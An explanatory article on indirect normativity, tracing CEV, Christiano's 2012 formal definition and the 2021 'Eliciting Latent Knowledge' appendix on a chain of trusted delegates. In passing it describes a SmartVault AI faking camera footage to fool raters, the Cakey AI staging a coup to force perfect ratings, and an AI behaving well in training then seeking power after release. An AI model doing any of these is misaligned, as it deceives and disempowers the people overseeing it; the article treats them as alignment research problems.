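# Defining a Utility Function by Delegation: The Indirect Normativity Appendix of "Eliciting Latent Knowledge"

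## Defining values by what people would conclude: proposals from 2004 to the mid-2010s

Indirect normativity is a way of giving an artificial intelligence (AI) a goal without first settling what is good. The designers describe a process that would work out what is good, usually a person or a group thinking for a long time in favourable conditions, and have the AI pursue whatever that process would conclude. The idea goes back at least to 2004. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out one later version in a short appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a technical report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. The report is mainly about getting an AI to tell people honestly what it knows. In the appendix, they asked how an AI's truthful answers to plain questions about the consequences of its actions could be turned into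 a goal that a very powerful AI could safely pursue.

### The SmartVault

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows about the world, including facts its overseers cannot observe. The report's running example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. The actuators are too complicated for people to operate, so an AI runs them. The AI is built around a predictor, a model that takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate the predicted footage, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted footage they would rate highly.

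However, a plan could score highly without protecting the diamond, by swapping in a fake or feeding the camera a false picture. The more elaborate the plan, the less likely a human viewer is to notice. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works even in the worst case, and they disliked the prospect of adding more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it.

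The hope in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" rests on the predictor getting the footage right. If the camera will show a diamond only because someone has tampered with it, the tampering must figure somewhere in the predictor's calculation. The paper therefore adds a reporter, a second output that draws on the same calculation and answers questions in ordinary language. People train it on easy cases, where they are sure what happened. Two different reporters would pass that training. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's calculation into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. Their answers match on the easy cases, so the training data don't favour the translator, and if the human raters make a mistake, the data favour the simulator, which copies it. Once the tampering is good enough to fool people, only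 the translator reports it. The paper considers a series of training methods meant to select the translator and finds ways for each to fail.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" limits the problem to what it calls narrow elicitation, which covers questions that people already understand and that have an unambiguous answer. Suppose Alice asks Bob for the capital of France and Bob says "Paris", but a tiny machine has replaced part of his brain and is producing the word. An AI that explains his answer by what he learned at school is plainly wrong, and ELK should catch the error. If the same sort of machine merely nudges Bob towards 7 when Alice asks for a random number, the paper allows the AI to call it chance, because human observers had no better explanation to begin with.

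To choose among actions, a powerful AI needs a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome or action a number for how good it is, which the AI can then try to make as high as possible. (Some earlier writing on machine ethics, such as the chapter *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, assigns the numbers to outcomes.) The question the AI most needs answered is therefore how good the consequences of an action would be. Christiano and colleagues put this question far outside narrow ELK, because judging the distant future may take concepts nobody has yet. Their example is deciding whether some alien form of life matters morally. Instead of asking the AI, they proposed in 2021 that people hand the judgment on, step by step, to others they trust, most often their own future selves. Proposals of this general kind date back to 2004.

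### Coherent extrapolated volition

The first of these proposals came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that an AI do what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. The proposal is known as CEV.

In coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a person's "volition" is what they would choose if they knew more, among other conditions, which can differ from what they actually choose. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the discussion forum where much of this debate took place, illustrates the difference with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has respected his decision but failed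 to help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. CEV applies the same reasoning to everyone. It is based on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". The last condition makes the extrapolation social as well as individual.

The AI repeats the prediction for all of humanity, not just its programmers, and looks for the desires that converge. Where idealized people would still disagree, it has no common wish to act on. How much would converge is an open question. A person's mood on first hearing an argument can affect whether she comes to trust it, and accidents that small could lead two extrapolations of the same person to different conclusions. Extrapolations of two different people could diverge even more easily.

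Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, named the general approach "indirect normativity." The term was in use by April 2012, when Christiano credited it to him, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought it to a wide readership. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example through what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Both CEV and Christiano's proposal, which used a single human thinker and no convergence test, fit that definition.

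### Christiano's definition of 2012

CEV lists the conditions for good reflection but does not say how to express them in terms a machine could use. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to write a goal of this kind as pure mathematics. His LessWrong summary, *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* (2012), proposes taking an emulation of a human, putting it in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources, and adopting whatever values it eventually settles on. He also argued, as a practical motive, that people working under the threat of catastrophe should spend their effort on surviving and leave what philosophy they can to someone with more time.

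The definition has two parts. One is H, a mathematical description of a particular human brain. Nobody can write such a description by hand, so Christiano defined H through a brute-force search for a model that explains neuroimaging data. The search must have a definite result, but no one has to carry it out, just as the trillionth digit of pi was definite before anyone computed it.

T is an idealized computer without limits. Christiano told one reader that it could be a Turing machine with an input tape or a version of Python with unlimited memory. The definition has H interact with this computer. Christiano expected the person to begin by building a very pleasant place to work, and then a community of colleagues, made from emulations of the person or of others, or drawn from simulated worlds like Earth. If the person starts a program that never stops, the process never produces a result,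 so T should interrupt anything that runs past a limit of, say, a million years. But Christiano also wanted the person to eventually be able to run computations of any length, so the same fixed limit can't apply to every computation.

When the person finishes thinking, they output a number, U. The AI's only goal is to make U as large as possible.

Christiano's process takes no input and returns a single number, which the AI tries to control. This understandably confused readers, one of whom thought U was a function that takes a description of the universe and returns a score between 0 and 1. The AI seems able to control the result of a fixed calculation because the person inside the calculation can use T to simulate the AI and its surroundings, watch what it does, and set the number accordingly. The result therefore depends on the AI's behavior even though no signal passes from our world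 into the calculation. Christiano had in mind an AI built on updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its own algorithm wherever that algorithm appears. Such an AI would have a reason to act as the simulated person would like.

One commenter compared the arrangement to a trade. The AI, which cares only about the H-and-T calculation, uses its power over our world to make it good. In exchange, the people inside the calculation, who care about our world but cannot affect it, give the AI a high number.

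Christiano wrote in the abstract that he did not think the proposal was an adequate solution to the control problem. He claimed that, to his knowledge, it was the first precisely specified goal to meet a standard he called "not terrible", meaning that an AI could pursue it without caveats or restrictions and not obviously bring about something awful. On LessWrong he was blunter and told readers they would not want to run an AI with these values. He valued the proposal's precision because it allowed people to raise concrete objections, which they did.

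### Could an AI act on it?

The first worry was computing power, since H alone would take an enormous search and no machine will ever run T. Defenders replied that an AI with the goal "follow what program X would output" only has to reason about X's likely output, not run X, just as people guess what they will think tomorrow without simulating their own brains. Christiano made the same point in the proposal, arguing that an AI that can follow any argument people can follow will know to avoid whatever people suspect U would rate badly, such as torture.

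A commenter tested that claim with a variation that replaces the neuroimaging data with a cryptographic hash of it, a short string from which nobody can in practice recover the data. The definition of H then begins with a search for the data that produced the hash. It still picks out the same person and the same U, and torture is still probably bad, but an AI that starts from the formal definition can no longer find this out. A definition can therefore fix U exactly and still leave the AI with no usable evidence about it. Christiano's fallback was that the AI could notice how well people predict one another and borrow their models, or ask them. The commenter wondered what it would ask, given that nobody knows how to formalize "torture". The commenter was less sure about the original, unhashed version, and offered only the intuition that an early AI would lack the hardware to derive a usable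 model of a human from brain scans.

Christiano himself had doubts about the proposal. The AI would have to draw mathematical conclusions from observing the world, and his sketch had it assume that its environment was drawn from a "universal distribution", which gives simpler programs more weight. An AI that took this assumption seriously might conclude that it lives in someone's simulation and act on guesses about the simulator's motives. Christiano expected a proper formulation of UDT to avoid this problem, but he wrote that if it did not, researchers would have to address the problem anyway.

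Participants in the thread also discussed what such an AI would do before it had worked out what it wants. One feared that it would gather resources in the meantime, since resources are useful for almost any goal, and wreck the existing world in the process. Another answered that an AI clever enough to see that it should take over the world could also see that it should do so without destroying anything. This participant was more worried that, with a realistic amount of computing power, the AI would do nothing at all. The reply has some merit, but it assumes that the AI would understand that it shouldn't destroy what people value by the time it understands that it should take over, and the hash example is a reason to doubt that.

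### Could the AI influence the person, and is it the right person?

If the number depends on what the simulated person observes the AI doing, the AI might act to steer that person towards an answer that is easy to maximize. The commenter who raised this came to see it as a strong argument against indirect normativity in general. The reply was that the AI cannot influence a process that takes no input from it. The person should receive no input and should not run the AI inside T, for the same reason they should not run any other dangerous AI there.

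Christiano accepted the precaution only for the early stages. Once the people inside are powerful enough, he wrote, they do let the AI in, because that is how they control it. They have to, because a calculation that never takes the AI's behaviour into account gives the same number whatever the AI does, which leaves the AI no reason to choose one action over another. The proposal therefore depends on the people inside becoming wise enough to examine the AI safely before they first look at it, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee that they will.

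Picking out the intended human raised technical difficulties. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* and its comments discuss a related version in which the designers give the AI a long string of digits that a person has produced and ask for the program most likely to have produced it. That program should work much like an emulation of the person. But the process that produced the string includes the person's room and the rest of the physical world, so someone has to specify which part of it is the human. The commenter who pointed this out expected clever tricks to handle the problem, but no one in the exchange supplied any.

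Other readers accepted H as the right person but asked how the process would affect them. If an experimenter shut someone away to solve a moral problem, that person might become resentful or ill and answer out of spite. Someone with total control of their surroundings might never get around to the problem. Christiano disagreed with the first scenario because the person would have company and a comfortable environment. But he added that one of the first things they would realize is that they are hypothetical, which might well change their view of how much hypothetical people matter. Another commenter extended this concern, arguing that if human values have a large selfish component, the people in the calculation may eventually realize they are hypothetical and have the AI serve them instead of the biological humans who started it. The commenter thought CEV had the same problem.

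*Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a post by someone whom others in the thread address as Mitchell, objected to Christiano's whole approach. Mitchell had admired CEV as a research programme to find out how humans actually make choices, idealize that procedure by its own standards, and give the result to an AI. Christiano's title promised to formalize value extrapolation, but in Mitchell's view he had formalized only the handing of the job to imaginary people and had left every detail of the extrapolation blank. A commenter replied that there was currently a viable attack only on the indirect problem, and asked anyone with a viable attack on the direct one to share it. Mitchell's description is accurate, but whether it counts as a criticism depends on how likely one thinks it is that people would solve the direct problem in time. Christiano had chosen the indirect route because he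 doubted they would.

### The argument nobody would state

In 2013 a LessWrong post, *An argument against indirect normativity*, announced a new objection but did not state it, because the forum banned discussion of "basilisks". These are, roughly, ideas that expose anyone who thinks them through to blackmail by another agent, possibly one that does not exist yet. The author reported that Christiano had heard the objection and agreed it was serious, and wrote that readers who understood both indirect normativity and basilisks could work it out in about five minutes.

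A person with unlimited computing power can model any agent, including agents that make threats, and if a threat works on that person, whoever made it can influence the number the AI is trying to maximize. One reply was almost certainly by Yudkowsky, since its writer mentions his own work on "TDT", Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. He agreed that blackmail could let a remote attacker take over an AI, but denied that the problem was specific to indirect normativity. He said any AI that reasons with a "logical" decision theory such as TDT or UDT is vulnerable, and so are more conventional designs once they meet opponents who can credibly commit themselves in advance. He added that MIRI was trying to work out how an agent could make blackmail unprofitable, and that nobody yet knew how to describe such a state of affairs.

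A second reply defended the indirect approach on the grounds that the people inside the calculation can notice any problem that people can notice now, and can refuse to bargain until they know how to do it well. On this view, the weak point is the outer AI, which might lose a bargaining game of its own and abandon the goal its designers gave it.

Neither reply resolves X. The first points out that other designs have the same problem, but this doesn't solve it, and Christiano's design seems more exposed than most because it gives one ordinary person the means to meet every possible blackmailer before that person has had time to become wiser. The second reply works as long as the person sees the danger first.

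### Rating actions instead of worlds

Christiano kept the idea of idealized reflection but changed what the reflection would evaluate. *Indirect decision theory*, an Arbital page that preserves a post from his mid-2010s blog about AI control, starts from the usual picture. In that picture, U(w) is how good Christiano would judge a possible world w to be after an idealized process of reflection. An AI should then take the action a with the highest expected value of U(w) given do(a), the supposition that the AI performs a.

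To use that formula, someone has to say which worlds are possible, how likely each one is, and what it means to suppose that the AI does something it may not in fact do. Philosophers disagree about the last of these, and a designer who writes an answer into the AI is stuck with it. Christiano suggested defining a different function, U′(a), which is how good he would judge the *action* a to be after the same reflection. The AI picks the action with the highest expected U′. Nobody needs to choose a theory of probability or decision beforehand, because the reflection can include working those out. In the meantime, an AI that is unsure what the reflection would conclude should act sensibly given its uncertainty.

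Christiano admitted that this feels like a cheat. The AI still has to be able to work out consequences, but the designer avoids committing early to a philosophical position that might be mistaken. He also thought U′ might be easier to define. A possible world is vast, and judging one might require people to think until they had become very different from who they are now, whereas actions are more familiar. The 2021 appendix also relies on a judgment about actions, since the last person in its chain gives an opinion on what the AI should do.

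One objection is that the reflecting person must now understand the consequences of every action. Christiano answered that the reflection only has to be as wise as the AI. If the person would approve of an action because of a remote effect that the AI cannot foresee, that approval could not have guided the AI anyway. He was less comfortable about how real systems would work internally. An advanced AI probably will not score its possible actions one at a time. It will have to decide what to think about, among other things, and "maximize the expected value of U" might be a principle that unifies the parts of such a system. He did not know whether "maximize the expected value of U′" could also unify them, and he considered this question the best remaining reason to study decision theory.

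## The 2021 definition: a chain of trusted people

When "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" came out in December 2021, a reader who had criticized Christiano's 2012 definition asked him what the new one was meant to fix. Christiano's main concern, which the same reader had raised years earlier, was that an AI might become good at acquiring power without ever being able to reason about the 2012 goal. He thought a second problem was smaller. The 2012 definition relied on a hypothetical person living in conditions very unlike anyone's real life, who might reach bad conclusions, or just different ones from ours.

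In 2021, Christiano wanted to build the utility function out of answers that an AI should find easy to give. Some are simple predictions about people, and the rest are predictions about the future that any power-seeking AI would have to make anyway. These people live in the real world, defended by their AI. Ideally they would be indistinguishable from the people who will actually exist, so that none of them could conclude that they must be a hypothetical person whose job is to work out the utility function. They can still choose to hand the question to a simulation of hypothetical people. More immediately, ARC was deciding whether to work on a restricted form of ELK, and Christiano wanted to know whether a restricted form could be any use for steering a powerful AI.

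| Proposal | Who deliberates | Where | What the AI must predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEV (2004) | All of humanity, idealized | In the AI's extrapolation of what people would become | What everyone would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and where those wishes converge |
| Christiano's 2012 definition | One person, plus any colleagues that person creates | In a mathematically defined environment with an unlimited computer | The number the person would finally output |
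| The 2021 appendix | A chain of people that starts with the AI's present user, mostly the user's own future selves | In possible futures that the AI is already considering | Ordinary facts about those people, and roughly what they would say |

### What narrow elicitation can supply

People would mostly use the restricted form, narrow elicitation, to find out why things look fine. Suppose the AI predicts footage of healthy people going about their lives. The obvious explanation is that the AI looked after them and a working camera recorded them. But the camera might be pointing at a moving picture, or the people might be actors trained to look happy. Narrow elicitation has to distinguish the obvious explanation from cases like these, where somebody has worked hard to make the scene look normal. The AI doesn't have to explain the trick, as long as it doesn't give the obvious explanation when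 that explanation is false.

Christiano and colleagues also considered an AI that assembles a strawberry from scratch. They did not expect ELK to settle whether the result is really a strawberry, because nobody has decided which arrangements of atoms count. But people can ask where it came from. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier strawberry, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange. The assembled one has no such history, and the AI should not claim that it does. They hoped that people could also trace human reflection back through ordinary causes to check whether it was working properly.

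People can use narrow elicitation to find out whether someone will be alive, fed and unhurt tomorrow, but not how good an action's consequences are. Christiano and colleagues expected questions about basic well-being to stay easy in any future that was going well, because once it is unclear whether people are alive or healthy, something has already gone wrong. People can therefore reject a plan that leads to an unclear case without resolving the case.

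### The Cakey plan

The appendix fills in one step of a larger plan, which Christiano and colleagues illustrated with a deliberately silly AI called Cakey. Its developers train it to bake cakes by scoring each one from 1 to 10 for deliciousness. Once Cakey is smart enough, it launches a coup and sets up a surveillance state that forces people to rate all its cakes 10 forever. The developers want Cakey's skills without training an AI that pursues high cake scores.

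The developers first use imitative generalization to search for instructions that would let a person with AI assistance (called amplification) bake as well as Cakey. The best instructions may be opaque, such as "run this physics simulation" with no explanation of what its variables mean. The second step is therefore to use ELK to connect the simulation to things people care about, such as whether somebody is alive. Third, the assisted person uses Cakey's knowledge and the answers from ELK to score predicted futures. Finally, the developers train a reward model to reproduce the scores and use it to train a new AI named Hopefully-Aligned-Cakey.

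The appendix describes how the person in the third step should choose the scores. Christiano and colleagues believed that ELK contained much of the difficulty of the whole plan, which depends on people being able to score futures using mundane facts. If scoring a future took deep insight into what is good, even perfect narrow ELK would not be enough. Good scores also don't make the fourth step safe, since the new AI could behave well throughout training and seek power after its release.

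### Choosing the delegates

An AI, M, is considering a set of possible worlds, such as those that would follow from each action it could take now. It may also have to predict what future copies of itself would do in those worlds, much as a chess program looks several moves ahead. M need not model every world in detail and would usually rely on rules of thumb.

The delegates are the possible people in those worlds to whom M's user could hand the next judgment. By default, the user chooses a near-future version of themselves, but they might pick someone else if they are about to die or think another person would decide more wisely. Even then, they might prefer to think for longer before handing over the judgment. The appendix describes an AI with a single user, though Christiano and colleagues thought the same discussion would apply to a firm or a group of friends.

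The user compares two delegates by making a local judgment, looking at what happens to each over a short period, such as a day, without trying to work out the distant consequences. In the appendix's example, one delegate is the user tomorrow if the AI locks the door, and the other is the user tomorrow if it doesn't. If the first got fed and the second missed a meal, the user would be inclined to pick the first. The user learns such things by questioning M through ELK, preferably with help from other AIs. For instance, two AIs could debate which delegate deserves more trust, each supporting its claims by asking M plain factual questions.

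The delegate whose decisions the user trusts most becomes H₁. H₁ picks H₂ from the same set of possible worlds. H₁ lives in the future, so nobody can ask them, and M instead predicts what they would say. H₂ picks H₃ in the same way, and the process continues for a long time. Finally, M predicts how much the last person in the chain, H_limit, would like each action M could take now, and takes the one H_limit would like most.

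Christiano and colleagues described all this in words. The following notation is a reconstruction. Let P be the set of possible delegates in all the worlds M is considering, and let A be the set of actions M could take now. Let u(h, k) be how highly person h would rate person k as a delegate, and let v(h, a) be how much h would like action a. If H₀ is the present user, then

Hₜ₊₁ = the k in P with the highest u(Hₜ, k)

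chosen action = the a in A with the highest v(H_limit, a)

The user can supply u(H₀, k) directly. M predicts every later value of u and every value of v. Separating u and v makes the procedure easier to state, but Christiano and colleagues expected a real version to combine them. Each person in the chain would help choose both whom to trust and what should happen in the world, and both kinds of judgment would become more refined further along the chain.

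In reality M cannot be sure which person an action will lead to, so the choice is among probability distributions over people. Write Dₜ for the distribution at step t. Then

Dₜ₊₁ = the D, among those M is considering, with the highest average u(h, k), where h comes from Dₜ and k from D

The ratings of different people in Dₜ then have to be combined. Christiano and colleagues believed there was a way to do this but didn't give one. With a simple average, if half the people in Dₜ rate delegates from 0 to 1 and the other half rate them from 0 to 100, the second half will almost entirely determine the result. M could rescale everyone's ratings to the same range, but then someone who barely cares would count as much as someone who cares a great deal. The problem is probably mild at the start of the chain, where everyone is a slightly different version of the same person, and worse later on.

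A distribution may still sometimes be preferable. A user who searches a huge number of possible people for the most trustworthy may find someone who ranked first because of a flaw the user couldn't see. Christiano and colleagues called this danger adverse selection and mentioned it as a reason to spread the choice over several people.

### Two actions that look the same today

An example with invented numbers shows how a distant delegate can decide what M does now. M can either lock the doors and do nothing else (Guard) or lock the doors and start a business (Build). Either way, the user eats, sleeps and comes to no harm over the next 24 hours. The user rates both versions of tomorrow's self 9 out of 10, so the local judgment gives no reason to prefer either action.

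Many steps later, the people in the chain have opinions about the far future. M predicts that by then it will control 40 units of resources under Build and 2 under Guard, and that whatever H_limit wants will probably require about 30. So it predicts that H_limit would rate Build 8 and Guard 2, and it starts the business today. M can make this choice without the user forming a view about the business and without determining what the 30 units are for.

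The reader who had asked about the 2012 version wondered how M could get such an opinion from H_limit, who would be thinking about their own life. M could put a copy of H_limit in a virtual environment and explain the situation, but then the copy would know it was not living in the real world. Christiano replied that, ideally, people at each stage would only say what they wanted for their own future, and nobody would ask H_limit about today's decision. If M couldn't provide what they wanted in one imagined future because it had gathered too little, it would go back and consider a different early action. In the example, a delegate in the Guard world asks for something that requires 30 units, M has 2, and the failure counts against Guard. Christiano did not think the pure form of this could work, partly because people who came to regret an early decision might not say so, knowing that they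 would never have existed had the decision been different.

Either way, M has to answer questions such as "What would I say next week if you did one thing now and another thing later?" Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether this was a reasonable demand, and thought it plausible only because any agent that plans far ahead must consider such possibilities at least implicitly.

### The assumptions behind the chain

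Christiano and colleagues listed four assumptions that the proposal needs:

1. It is relatively easy to keep people safe and fairly happy, even while their AI carries out complex plans to gain flexible influence, meaning money, power and other resources that can later serve whatever goals people settle on.
2. People are content for AI systems mostly to wait until future people work out what is good, and in the meantime to do the basics according to current moral views. Doing the basics is compatible with acquiring resources and keeping people safe.
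3. The AI can do basic reasoning about what people want and what future people will say, at least as complex as the reasoning in the report.
4. The people in the chain are basically reasonable, and can reason about their situation at the same level.

In a footnote, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" identified the first two with an idea that Christiano named after an argument in game theory. In some symmetric games where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any move and then copy that strategy. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019) applied the idea to AI. Christiano supposed that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. If people and their AIs start with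 99% of the world's resources, they should then be able to keep roughly that share.

He needed the assumption for an argument by Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, which treats the contest as zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is always the other's loss. Real contests often aren't zero-sum. In *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a commenter listed threats to destroy value among the exceptions, along with several reasons why it might be easier to gather influence for some goals than for others. For instance, it may be easier to build AIs that pursue goals whose success is easy to check, and to coordinate many actors around a simple goal.

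Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, thought that "assumption" was a misleading name for something researchers would have to work to make true. Christiano answered that he meant it as a premise for arguments of the form "under a strategy-stealing assumption, this AI would result in an OK outcome". The appendix contains an argument of that form. Dai also noticed that people were using the name for two claims. The narrower claim is that people can get a similar amount of flexible influence, and the broader one adds that this influence would be enough for things to turn out well. The appendix's argument depends on the broader claim, and its second assumption covers much of what that claim adds.

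The second assumption also draws on Christiano's 2021 essay about decoupling deliberation from competition. Deliberation includes working out what we want, learning from one another and settling disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars, and it pushes people to change in whatever ways help them win. Alice and Bob could agree to stop competing while they think, but they would have to halt any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later. Christiano proposed instead that their AIs compete on their behalf and keep them safe while they deliberate at their own pace. Once Alice and Bob know what they want, they tell the AIs how to use the influence the AIs have gained. The 2021 chain follows the people as they deliberate.

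Christiano estimated that delaying space settlement would lose about a billionth of the future's value per year, so even a very long wait would lose little. The harder problem is whether competition would leave people enough time to deliberate. He had been imagining biological humans deliberating for ten years or more, perhaps as much as a generation, and conceded in the comments that this might not be realistic.

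The fourth assumption is modest, and it doesn't guarantee that reasonable people end up anywhere good, so H_limit could be someone who has gone down a bad path. In the same month as the report, Christiano told Filan (2021), the host of a podcast on AI safety research, that such people would be "sort of by construction" happy with where they were.

### How much must the AI foresee?

Christiano and colleagues did not expect even a much more powerful AI than those of 2021 to predict in any detail what people would think after centuries of reflection. They argued that it would only need to keep people safe, gain flexible influence for them, and use that influence once they knew what they wanted. If no AI could gain influence over the far future, an aligned AI would lose nothing by concentrating on the near term. If an unaligned AI could gain such influence, an equally capable aligned AI could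 use the same rules of thumb about power, and it would surely understand that future people would be unhappy to be disempowered.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" made a similar argument about the chain. An unaligned AI has to reason about gathering resources for future copies of itself, which will gather resources for still later copies. An AI that can reason about this sequence should be able to reason about a sequence of people delegating to one another, provided it also understands what "safe" means to them and how they want to change.

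The Guard and Build example supports this as long as resources can be converted into whatever H_limit wants. Now suppose Build involves draining a wetland, and there is a probability p that H_limit will care about the wetland a great deal. If it does, it would rate Build 0 and Guard 6. Otherwise it would rate Build 8 and Guard 2, as before. The expected rating is 8(1 − p) for Build and 2(1 − p) + 6p for Guard, so Build is better only if p is below one half. M now needs at least a rough idea of what H_limit will care about. Current moral views would give an actual wetland some protection, since many people already object to draining wetlands, but they would give none to something whose value nobody has recognized yet. M could refuse to do anything irreversible, but an unaligned rival wouldn't have to, and the refusal might leave M with less influence than it was supposed to gain.

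Keeping people alive takes resources. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* notes that some values require humans to survive so that they can say what resources should eventually be used for. Other values don't require this, since an AI that wants paperclips, for example, already knows what to do with its resources. In effect, the first assumption is that protecting people takes few enough resources for this difference not to matter much.

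In a comment on paulfchristiano's post, Dai made the related point that people make mistakes about their own long-term interests, and that an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that plans directly for what they would want on reflection. Christiano replied that he meant short-term preferences like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", not instructions like starting a car company. Dai suspected him of using a narrow notion of preference when arguing that the AI would be safe and a broad one when arguing that it would be competitive. Christiano said he had meant preferences on reflection, since users can't always tell whether they are in control. The chain separates the two notions more clearly than they were separated in 2019, with narrow judgments at each step and a broad one at the end. But the broad judgment is M's prediction about a distant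 person, so the AI's competitiveness still depends on that prediction being roughly right.

Measuring even "influence" takes some understanding of people. Describing to Filan how he expected things to go wrong by default, Christiano compared humanity to someone who is very rich on paper and gives instructions to subordinates, but never manages to make anything happen. An AI that only counted the money would rate that person as powerful. M has to predict whether people would get what they asked for, though it can do that without predicting what they will ask for.

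The reader of the 2021 appendix also objected that the chain could lead to someone in a world to which M assigns very low probability, and that a power-seeking AI has little reason to be good at predicting people in such worlds. Christiano answered that he imagined delegating to people very similar to those who would actually exist, and that very alien people scared him for several reasons, including this one. The simple version of the procedure doesn't enforce that restriction, because each person may pick a favourite from any world M is considering. Choosing among probability distributions helps, because nobody can then select a single lucky individual and ignore the more likely results of the same action. But over a long chain, each choice could still favour futures a little further from those M has any reason to predict well.

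## How the chain could go wrong, and the replies

Each person in the chain has to choose the next one well, and small mistakes could add up. To use invented numbers, suppose there is one handover a day, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a lasting error. The chance of ten years without such an error is 0.999 to the power 3,650, or about 3%. For a 90% chance, the error rate would have to fall to about 1 in 35,000. Yet a risk of 1 in 1,000 is small enough that nobody would notice it on any particular day.

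Christiano and colleagues accepted this risk as "essentially inevitable". People in ordinary life already make choices that affect who they will be tomorrow, so their hope of eventually reaching good conclusions depends on the same "bucket brigade". With the AI's help, they can be as cautious about how they grow and learn as they were without it. Anyone who distrusts human judgment can hand the decision to a machine, though Christiano and colleagues cared more about keeping cautious people competitive. They also admitted that future people might never work out what to do. But those people will have many generations to try and can build any tool we could have built, so if they fail, there isn't much hope for other approaches either.

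How much drift matters depends on whether later people can correct it. If the daily error rate stays at 1 in 1,000, but someone who has gone wrong has a 1 in 100 chance each day of noticing and correcting the mistake, then a person far along the chain has about a 91% chance of being on course, however long the chain is. Because every delegate picks from the same set of possible worlds, one who regrets a decision can even hand over to a version of themselves who never made it, which isn't possible in ordinary life. But they have to recognize the mistake first, and that may be harder for someone who has joined a cult than for someone who trusted a bad newspaper, because the cult member may come to see leaving as the mistake.

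The comparison with ordinary life also leaves out adverse selection, because people don't normally search through millions of possible versions of tomorrow to find the future self they would trust most.

### Carlsmith's objections to idealized values

The chain can go wrong only if there is a right answer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the view that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealized version of you would value. He had treated this view as roughly his best guess about the nature of value, but he worried that it was circular, gave no definite answer, and made people too passive about their own values.

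One of Carlsmith's examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. Should an altruist's idealized self have read it? The altruist's present attitudes could settle the question, but they may be confused or mistaken, and nothing would correct them. The idealized attitudes could settle it instead, but then someone has to specify which idealization produces them. Carlsmith compared that second option to saying that the best voting procedure is the one the best voting procedure would choose. The idealized self's approval of the process that produced it doesn't help much, because a competent brainwasher could arrange that too.

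The chain avoids the circle by starting with the user's actual judgment about tomorrow and letting each later person revise the standards. But the final delegates will approve of where they are whether or not the chain went well, so their approval is little evidence that it did. Carlsmith also found every stopping point arbitrary. If ten copies of you thinking for a thousand years settle what is valuable, why not a hundred copies, or a billion years? In the appendix, the process runs "for a long time", so the same question applies.

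Carlsmith's worry about indefinite answers applies fully to the chain, and CEV faces it too. Someone could end up with quite different values depending on the order in which they meet people and read books. Carlsmith suggested tolerating a good deal of this. Someone's possible idealized selves may disagree about a lot, but hardly any of them will want to spend their resources on eating bricks. Early on, M mostly needs that modest sort of agreement, because nearly every version of the user will want to be alive and to have influence. The disagreements matter once M has to use that influence, or do something irreversible, before people have made up their minds.

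On passivity, Carlsmith thought that people partly create their values by choosing, and can't simply find them by consulting a hypothetical self. A friend of his was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self. People in the chain can make this kind of choice as they go. However, M acts today on a forecast of H_limit, whom the present user might disown, and in the simple procedure the user answers questions only about H₁. In a version where everyone in the chain also helps choose what happens in the world, the present user would have some say, but Christiano and colleagues did not specify how much.

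A commenter on Carlsmith's essay added that people with firm convictions have something to lose by deferring to a long process of reflection, and may prefer a process unlikely to change them much. A user can try to ensure this by always choosing a delegate similar to themselves, but after thousands of small steps the last delegate could still be very different from the user.

### The paperclip advertisement

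Someone might also cause the drift deliberately. Subtle manipulation is influence that changes what a person will later conclude without doing anything the person would notice or object to. In Christiano and colleagues' example, a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible chooses a ten-second advertisement for the user to watch. Five years later, the user decides that paperclips are great and devotes their time to making them. The user can look back and find nothing wrong. If M evaluates the outcome by what the user eventually concludes, it will rate the outcome as excellent and have no reason to warn the user about the advertisement.

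Narrow elicitation can't reveal the problem, because it only separates explanations that people understand from everything else, which includes both random noise and a clever plan that works for incomprehensible reasons. M may therefore attribute the advertisement's effect to chance, as it may the effect of the tiny machine that nudges Bob towards 7. A more ambitious form of ELK might tell the user whether something they wouldn't approve of had influenced them, but Christiano and colleagues doubted that their methods could achieve this.

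"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" relies on manipulation of the user's values being rare unless somebody carefully selects for it. Before watching anything, the user doesn't know how advertisements affect their values and so has no strong preference among them. M can consider all the versions of the user who might have watched different advertisements and average their opinions.

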